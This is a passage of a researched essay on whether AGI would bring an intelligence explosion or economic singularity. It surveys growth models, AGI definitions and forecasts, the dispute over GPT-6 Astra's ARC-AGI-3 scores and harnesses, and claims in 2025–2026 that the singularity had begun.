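That second condition is hard to meet. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is longer than five weeks, so the faster progress would have to come from improving existing models or from training that needs much less computing power. On the limited data available, an explosion from software alone is also impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the leading models grow, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return at 1, the boundary at which progress would continue at the same rate without accelerating.

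### An explosion that stays narrow

If the loop became self-sustaining, it might accelerate only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. Suppose every doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds one unit of programming skill, but the first adds one unit of legal judgement, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. Programming skill would rise without limit, while legal judgement would never gain more than two units. This could happen if AI can learn programming by checking its own answers but needs human data to learn law.

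They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would favour work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, and might also produce new materials through computational chemistry. Progress in messier fields could stay slow. This would be an intelligence explosion without AGI, since the definition of an explosion doesn't require general ability. It would not produce superintelligence, and people could still foresee much of what happened outside the accelerated fields.

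Even the narrow explosion could stop early. Suppose training a model involves two steps of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would fall only by half. Some steps also have a ceiling. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve holds it back.

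A narrow intelligence explosion could also lead to AGI. While improving its benchmark scores, a system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. Applying the algorithm to law, medicine or teaching could quickly close the gaps that kept AI from being general. AGI would then result from the explosion rather than cause it.

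## Whether AGI could arrive without a singularity

A single AGI that costs too much to copy would not bring about a singularity. A cheap, widely available AGI that is still improving is a harder case. AI could then go from human level to far beyond it in a few years, while most people's lives changed no faster than they did in the twentieth century. That would be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, but not the singularity Ulam described, because human affairs would have continued in their familiar form.

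A jump in what AI can do may take a long time to transform the world, because most useful things require many steps and AI may speed up only some of them. An AGI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but a factory still has to make it, patients have to take it long enough to show it is safe, a regulator has to approve it, and doctors have to start prescribing it.

### The weak-links model

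Suppose making one unit of a product takes ten tasks, and each takes a worker one hour. If AI makes five of the tasks instant and free, a unit takes five hours instead of ten, so the same workforce can make twice as much. If AI does nine of the tasks, output rises tenfold. After that, further improvements in AI don't raise output until it can do the tenth task.

Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included them in a growth model in 2019. They found that weak links may limit growth, but that growth could still become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies several models of self-improvement, has since tried to measure how much weak links limit growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that people have 100 million times more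 transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person still has to decide which one.

The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a value of 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, they calculate that it would multiply output by

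(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If cognitive work makes up about a third of GDP, which is a rough assumption, automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by only 18%.

That calculation assumes that the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do not take up other work. If they and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks, and they did those tasks as well as the people already there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ) and the gain would be almost 80%.

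| Share of GDP that AI automates | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times as much | 1.03 times as much |
| One-third (cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The last column is too optimistic for the first few years, because a lawyer can't become an electrician in a month. Over a generation, it may be closer to the truth than the column beside it. It also shows that weak links can keep output finite without preventing a transformation. An economy stuck at 99% automation would never reach infinite output, but that limit would probably not matter to people who were hundreds of times richer.

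Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Better machines raised productivity mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them.

Their evidence on which tasks firms automated, and when, is weak because it comes from asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kind of task. If firms automated tasks at only half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

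Jones and Tonetti also base their main simulation of the future on the 3.6-point figure, assuming that AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then accelerates until income becomes infinite in about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it already departs from the historical pattern at the outset. These figures come from a March 2026 draft and may change. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November.

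### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs of a coming singularity in economic data. He defines the singularity as a boundary that computing and AI cross, after which economic growth accelerates sharply. He argues that fast progress in computing does not imply this acceleration, because the economy "does not run on bits alone". Consumers need food, and factories need labour, energy and raw materials as well as information.

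Nordhaus argues that the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, producers shift towards the rapidly improving input, and growth keeps rising. If it is below one, the slowly improving inputs come to dominate costs, and further progress in computing eventually stops affecting growth.

His first test concerns consumers. If the price of a product halves and people buy 50% more of it, they spend three-quarters as much on it as before, and its share of the economy shrinks. If they buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and its share grows. Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending across 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012. On the whole, products that became relatively cheaper took a smaller share of spending, the pattern that leads to stagnation.

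The other tests concern production. Nordhaus simulated an economy heading for a singularity, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive every year. He derived six predictions and checked them against American data. Two of them were that productivity growth would speed up and that capital's share of income would approach 100%, because workers would contribute less and less. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* reports that the data contradicted four of the six. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing down, according to the summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which the post takes to mean not before 2100.

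Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before language models were in wide use, but newer figures are available for one of his indicators. In Jones and Tonetti's data for American private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. A singularity would require the share to rise, but at this pace it would not reach 100% until about 2170.

There are two reasons to be careful with Nordhaus's conclusion. He says that unbounded growth requires an elasticity of substitution above one in production, but Jones and Tonetti get explosive growth with an elasticity of 0.3, provided that machines eventually take over every task. An economy could therefore fail his test and still have explosive growth. Economic statistics might also give little warning. When Jones and Tonetti ran their main simulation with full automation, with nearly full automation, and with 3% of tasks left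 permanently to people, growth looked the same in all three cases for 75 years.

### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the opposing case most fully in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They argue that explosive growth, meaning about 30% a year or ten times today's rate, is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. The questions they left open include regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation.

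Jones and Tonetti's argument starts from the fact that an economy can invest in more machines but not in more workers. They assume that capital is worth two and a half years' output, that a fifth of output goes into new capital, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. A dollar of capital therefore produces 40 cents of output a year. Eight cents of that become new capital and five cents' worth of the old capital wears out, so the stock grows by 3% a year.

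In today's economy, capital can't grow faster than the workforce for long, because there are too few people to run the extra machines. If machines did all the work, this limit would disappear and output would grow in step with capital. Capital would grow by 11% a year if machines were twice as productive, and by 27% if they were four times as productive. The machines would also do research, which would make the next machines even more productive.

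Even this explosion would take time, because the new machines, factories and power stations would have to be built. At 27% growth a year, the economy would double in just under three years.

Many sceptics accept this theory. Matt Clancy, who argued against Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu), conceded in his introduction to the debate that "some pretty mainstream models of economic growth" imply much faster growth once AI can do any mental work. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that a slightly modified textbook model can produce explosive growth.

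The two sides disagree about whether machines will soon take over nearly all remaining tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces most of the dispute to how seriously people take weak links. In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, because its author expects automation earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

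AGI does not settle this disagreement, because the explosion requires machines that can do practically every task, including physical ones. Jones and Tonetti's examples are rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. AGI might quickly design robots to do these things, as a defender of explosive growth could reply, but the explosion would still have to wait until firms had built the robots in large numbers and customers had accepted them.

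Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* reaches a stronger conclusion. In his model, AGI makes economic growth depend on growth in computing power instead of human labour. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining AGI in economic terms. That definition makes the model clearer, but an AGI that can take over the economy's essential work has already overcome the bottlenecks that a purely cognitive AGI would face.

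### Moll, Imas and a bet on growth

Moll and Imas defend the possibility of AGI without an economic singularity most directly. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue, but that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, which would still be a major change because it would double the economy in about fifteen years. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the economy ten times as large in fifteen years and a hundred times in thirty.

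They list five conditions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth. Firms would have to automate quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than on personal services or scarce land. There would have to be enough buyers, and firms willing to invest. Cyberattacks must not destroy too much of the gain. And AI would have to speed up technological progress in general by automating research. The spending condition is easy to overlook. If AI makes legal advice almost free and people use the savings to hire nannies, growth then depends on how fast nannies become more productive.

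Moll has bet money on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces the terms of the bet, which is on whether American GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump would not be enough. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will happen, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, MacAskill's side needs only a 20% chance of winning to break even, so taking the bet doesn't imply he thinks explosive growth is likely.

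*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how growth that fast might come about. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 2026.

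The extreme scenario can be consistent with the earlier calculation, in which automating all cognitive work adds only 18% to output, because the 18% is a one-off gain and the scenario describes a yearly growth rate. If the whole gain arrived within a year, it would win MacAskill's bet, even if growth then fell back to 2%. One year of explosive growth would therefore not show that a singularity had begun.

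### Quiggin's knife-edge

The essay by Moll and Imas reminded the Australian economist John Quiggin that he had sketched the relevant analysis in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. He reissued the review in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026).

Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005) takes only one part of Kurzweil's case seriously, the falling price of computing. He saw two possible economic effects. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things, only faster and more cheaply, until computing became a free good, like air, and its contribution to growth shrank to zero. Or digital technology could spread through one industry after another, as it had through photography and music, and each would start to improve at the pace of computing. Communications had improved by 4 or 5% a year before going digital and by about 70% a year afterwards.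 A few years of growth like that across the economy, he wrote, would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing. Computing takes up a growing share of the economy if halving its price leads people to buy more than twice as much, and a shrinking share if they buy less than that. Steady growth of about 3% a year continues only if they buy almost exactly twice as much, which is why Quiggin calls the result a knife-edge. He thought the true elasticity was a little above one.

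The argument still frames the question well, and it applies to AI with little change. An AGI that produced unlimited mathematics would not make a country rich if few people wanted to buy mathematics. Robin Hanson makes this point in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, where he also doubts that large gains in maths and coding alone would soon transform society.

But AGI would probably raise Quiggin's elasticity, because computing that can do any office job has far more uses than computing that can only store photographs. Quiggin considered the singularity science fiction, but he did not rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

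### When every test takes time

The need to run experiments could slow science and technology even if there were enough money and demand. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, after engineers had built a large enough particle collider. A superintelligence might have made the prediction sooner, but it would still have needed the collider.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how far intelligence can shorten a search of this kind. A researcher faces a pool of ideas, only some of which work, and every test takes the same fixed time. Intelligence is the probability β of recognizing the best idea in the pool. Otherwise the researcher picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are good, the chance of picking a good one is

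β + (1 − β)r

Suppose β is 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If one idea in ten is good, the ordinary researcher finds one on 19% of attempts and the superintelligent one on 91%, so the superintelligent researcher is about 4.8 times as fast. If only one idea in a hundred is good, the ratio rises to 8.3. The ratio cannot exceed nine, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1, however rare good ideas become.

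Luuk's simulations lead to what he calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. When almost any idea worked, a superintelligent researcher was only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one, because the ordinary researcher wasted little time. When he added three useless ideas for every real one, the superintelligent researcher was 7.5 times as fast. It had slowed slightly, from twelve steps to thirteen, but the ordinary researcher had slowed much more. In the physical world, a search that gives intelligence a large advantage also requires many slow tests. Even a researcher who always picked the best idea took 902 units of time when each test was slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

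The general point is right, but the ceiling of nine follows from the numbers Luuk chose. If ordinary researchers recognized the best idea once in a thousand attempts, the ceiling would be 900. His simulations with much weaker researchers produced advantages of up to 82 times. The model also fixes the time per test. A more intelligent researcher might design one experiment that answers ten questions, run a hundred experiments at once, or replace some experiments with a simulation. Luuk's results show that choosing better ideas can't shorten a test, but leave open how far a superintelligence could reduce the number or length of the tests.

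Waiting for permission has a similar effect. When ten steps in the digital search required outside approval, the advantage of superintelligence over ordinary intelligence fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent researcher wasted almost no time on bad ideas, so waiting took up a larger share of its total time. Regulation could therefore slow the most capable systems most, relative to what they could otherwise do.

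Luuk accepts that tests can be very fast in purely digital fields, so in his model AI can improve itself much faster than it improves medicine or manufacturing.

Imas and several co-authors estimate that if AI took over the non-physical part of research, output would double in some fields and rise fifteenfold in computer science and statistics, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*. In the ten-task example, output doubles when half of the work still needs people, and by the same arithmetic a fifteenfold rise would leave only about a fifteenth of the work to them. The paper also distinguishes competence at individual tasks from the ability to coordinate work within a firm, which AI might not achieve until later.

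### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University extend this argument to society as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. Each stage has its own speed, and they expect the last to take decades. They consider electricity a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors.

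In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the arrival of AGI would not mark a sudden change in AI's effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose power was obvious as soon as it exploded. If a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, businesses would still have to find out what the system was good for, and governments would have no particular reason to change their policies that day.

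Writers who expect a fast transition reply that AI spreads differently from electricity. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI much faster than this history suggests, often before their employers had decided how to handle it. Unlike an electric motor, an AGI could also plan how to reorganize the factory around itself, write the new software and train the staff. A self-improvement loop needs very few adopters, because AI companies can use their own systems for research.

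These replies are strong for AI research but weaker for the rest of society. A doctor can start using a chatbot this afternoon, but a hospital that wants to let AI prescribe drugs has to settle who is liable for mistakes, connect the system to its records and convince a regulator, and some of those steps are slow by design.

The two camps later found that they agreed on more than the titles of their work suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in *Asterisk* with several *AI 2027* authors. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Part of the dispute is therefore about what people mean by "AGI". An unreliable system without robots could easily be a normal technology even if it matches the median person on most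 cognitive tasks, unlike a system that can replace people at everything.

In his 2026 essay (cited here from Huxiu's Chinese translation), Jones treats "normal technology" and greatly accelerated growth as the two extremes for the next 25 to 30 years. He thinks both are possible but expects an outcome somewhere between them. He warns, however, that weak links delay AI's benefits but not its harms, because producing something requires every link in the chain, while an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software and ordinary at everything else would add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to bring down the financial system.

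## Whether either arrival can be dated

AGI and the singularity can be one event only if each happens at some time. Whether AGI meets this condition depends on how people define it, and current definitions differ widely in how much they require.

### Rival bars for AGI

Genewein and colleagues count a system as AGI if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. A stricter definition requires it to match an expert in every field. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs reasoning tests for AI, defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

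A bright ten-year-old learns quickly enough to meet ARC Prize's standard but couldn't do most paid work. An AI that had learned every office job from millions of examples, and needed millions more to learn a new one, could do the work but would learn too slowly to meet that standard.

The date also depends on whether a definition requires human-level ability at "most" tasks or at "every" task, since AI meets the second only when it reaches human level at the task it is worst at. Suppose AI reaches human level at ten kinds of task, one a year from 2021 to 2030. It can do most of them in 2026 and all of them in 2030. If the last task took until 2045 instead, the first date would stay the same and the second would move by fifteen years.

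Real AI systems are at least this uneven. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test, released in March 2026, consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored badly at first on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that untrained members of the public finish in about ten minutes each. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this was puzzling, because Sol had solved mathematics problems that had been open for decades.

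### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Metaculus has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". Both require a single system to pass several tests. The tests for the weaker system include a Turing test, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and an old Atari game. Those for the stronger system include a two-hour Turing test, exam questions from many fields, hard programming problems and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one.

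The robot requirement probably accounts for much of that four-year gap, since language models already do well on exams and programming problems. The later date may therefore be too late for a definition of AGI that requires only cognitive skills.

The Forecasting Research Institute sets a different threshold for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The system must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, experts gave a median date of 2050, and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 2047.

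| What AI has to do | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pass Metaculus's weaker list of tests | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Pass Metaculus's stronger list, including robotics | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
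| Make every occupation automatable | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 2098 |

The bars don't explain all of this seventy-year spread, because different groups answered the questions. Metaculus users may be more optimistic than the institute's experts. The fairest comparisons are between two answers from the same group, which differ by four years on Metaculus and by 56 years in the AI Impacts survey.

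Forecasts also change a lot even when the milestone stays the same. Between two AI Impacts surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for the automation of all labour moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even with the same definition. They also point out that no AGI forecast has resolved yet, so researchers cannot check anyone's accuracy.

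### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. Earlier in the year, Brockman had said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

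Gizmodo quotes Brockman's prediction that in a couple of years people would look back and place the creation of AGI at "about this time". This is more cautious than "the AGI era" suggests, because the date is approximate and could be confirmed only in hindsight.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was less cautious, posting on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were on the way, Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He had earlier told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World. Shortly before the September post, he had dismissed the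 term AGI as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

Much of the case for Astra came from its result on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9%, but ARC Prize had tested the model with two harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with the other, which also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

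Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But people don't have to write notes to remember what they were just thinking, so the second harness seems closer to how a person plays. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% on the second harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

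The choice of harness also affects the date. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5, an older model than Astra, from 30.2% to clearing every level. If the harness counts as part of the AI system, a model available before September needed only this added software to pass the test.

ARC Prize's definition requires learning "as efficiently as a human". Astra was more efficient when measured by actions, using fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines even after AI learned to finish the games. But Astra was much less efficient when measured by money. Its best run cost $18,817, which would have paid ARC Prize's human testers to complete more than a thousand games, far more than the test contains.

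ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize released the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games in the test have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. Walsh, who had earlier argued against the singularity, told Information Age that the test measures only one part of AGI. He thinks the "general" in AGI probably means that there will never be a single test for it.

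In other tests, run at launch by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks, but worse on tasks weighted by their economic value and on customer support for banks. It had therefore moved closer to ARC Prize's standard for AGI but, in some areas, further from the standard based on paid work.

### Marcus's ten tasks

The strongest public objection came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus replied within hours of Huang's post, saying Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". But in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums member gleem quotes a post in which Marcus calls the model, Astra, "pretty impressive" and says several reports suggest a genuine advance.

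Marcus did have a written standard, set out in a December 2024 bet with Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, which they agreed would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it doesn't. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. A panel of judges will decide. Marcus thought Astra might meet the standard for one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

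Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the bar for AGI towards superintelligence. The objection is partly right. AI must do eight of the ten tasks to win the bet, and three of the ten are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries. AI therefore can't win without doing something that almost no human can do, which is a very high bar if AGI means matching the median person. But Marcus and Brundage had published the list 20 months earlier, so he did not raise the bar in response to Astra. And if his estimate is right, Astra falls short on most of the easier tasks too.

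Forrester says that Astra has reached "competent AGI", the first of four stages in its own written standard from August 2025. This stage requires a system to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. That usefully describes a good AI agent, but it leaves out most of what "general" means.

Two groups had written down their criteria in advance, which is the best protection against changing them later, and still gave opposite answers about the same model. Nobody seems to have tested Astra against the standard that would suit Brockman best, the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks.

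The dispute was still unresolved in December, although OpenAI had since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi judged the new version more intelligent but less useful in many ways, another case of some abilities improving while others got worse. By then, some of the public argument had shifted from AGI to superintelligence.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He still expected daily life to change gradually, with people quickly getting used to each new advance. He also described the help that AI already gave AI researchers as an early form of recursive self-improvement, though not the same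 as a system rewriting itself unaided.

Altman said in June 2025 that takeoff had started, but Brockman, his company's president, thought in 2026 that AGI was still 20 to 30% away. These claims are hard to reconcile, because takeoff in the usual sense can't start before AGI. Altman must have meant something looser by "takeoff", perhaps only that progress had become fast and would not stop.

The next wave of claims came after 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Musk posted that superintelligence had arrived and added "Welcome to the Singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. He did not name a model or give specific evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*,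 reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". The educator Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, suggested that the singularity might begin with a week of results like these, but described the proof as claimed.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that AI still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do with about 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* quotes his conclusion that this would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". One reader objected that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training. That's a fair point about how quickly people learn, but it doesn't support Musk's claim, because a proof, even a correct one of a famous conjecture, is an achievement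 in one field, and superintelligence has to cover nearly all of them. The proof was also joint work with a professional mathematician.

### Klainerman's objection

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) had already disputed the event-horizon remarks in October. He takes the event horizon to mean the point where an AI system can keep improving itself without human direction, and argues that no existing system is close to that point.

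He considers three examples. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, but used a learning method that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software, tests the changes on programming problems, and can get better at making later changes. AlphaEvolve proposes better algorithms, including some that help to train the language model it runs on. The last two improve parts of their own machinery, but none of the three has shown a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

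Klainerman compares this with attempts to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have made many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another, and reactions that work in isolation may fail when other compounds are present. AI companies might similarly automate coding, data preparation and testing one by one without getting a loop that runs by itself.

The comparison with artificial cells is a good warning against adding up separate successes. It is weaker as a forecast, because biologists have no partly artificial cell that they can keep alive by hand while they replace its parts. AI companies have something similar in their research, which already works with people doing it and which they can hand over to machines one task at a time.

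His other argument is about new ideas. AI systems learn by minimizing a measure of error that people supply, and Klainerman asks what measure could have led to the discovery of algebra or evolution. He thinks proofs are poor evidence of this kind of creativity. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. A machine might produce many results like Abel's without ever producing a theory like Galois's.

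Klainerman would presumably say the same about the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose importance depends on whether it contains a new idea like Galois's. But an intelligence explosion may not require such ideas, since AI has mostly improved through many small changes. It requires only a self-sustaining acceleration, even if people are still involved, and the estimates of Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI had not reached even that. Klainerman is therefore probably right that Altman and Musk spoke too soon, though his standard is stricter than necessary.

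### Whether a gradual singularity is still a singularity

Altman's gentle singularity closely fits the first of Yudkowsky's three senses, accelerating change, but in that sense it has no date. Altman describes progress as a smooth exponential that looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back. That would have been equally true in 1985, so the shape of the curve is no reason to say that takeoff had started by June 2025.

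A singularity in the second sense requires people's forecasts to fail. Altman borrows Vinge's metaphor but predicts that the 2030s will feel fairly familiar. If he turns out to be right, nothing will have happened that Vinge would have called a singularity.

Forecasts could also fail gradually. People might now be able to foresee the main features of the world ten years ahead, later only two years, and then only a few months. This would eventually be a singularity in Vinge's sense, but historians would have to choose which stage to call the beginning. Failed forecasts about AI alone, such as ARC Prize's belief that efficiency would continue to separate people from machines, are not enough to show that a singularity has begun, because forecasts about the world in general have to fail.

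An intelligence explosion is rapid by definition, but its effects can still be gradual for nearly everyone outside the AI companies. This is the most plausible way for both halves of Altman's claim to be true. The point at which the chain reaction of improvements becomes self-sustaining is also a better candidate for a starting date than either of the other senses offers. But researchers would have to estimate that point afterwards from rough data, and progress might fall back below it if a bottleneck appeared.

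### Whether anyone could tell

The black-hole metaphor suggests that people would not notice passing the point of no return. According to general relativity, someone who falls into a large enough black hole feels nothing special when they cross the event horizon. The horizon is the boundary beyond which light will never escape, so its position depends partly on what falls in later. If the metaphor is accurate, Musk and Altman had no way of knowing which side of the horizon they were on.

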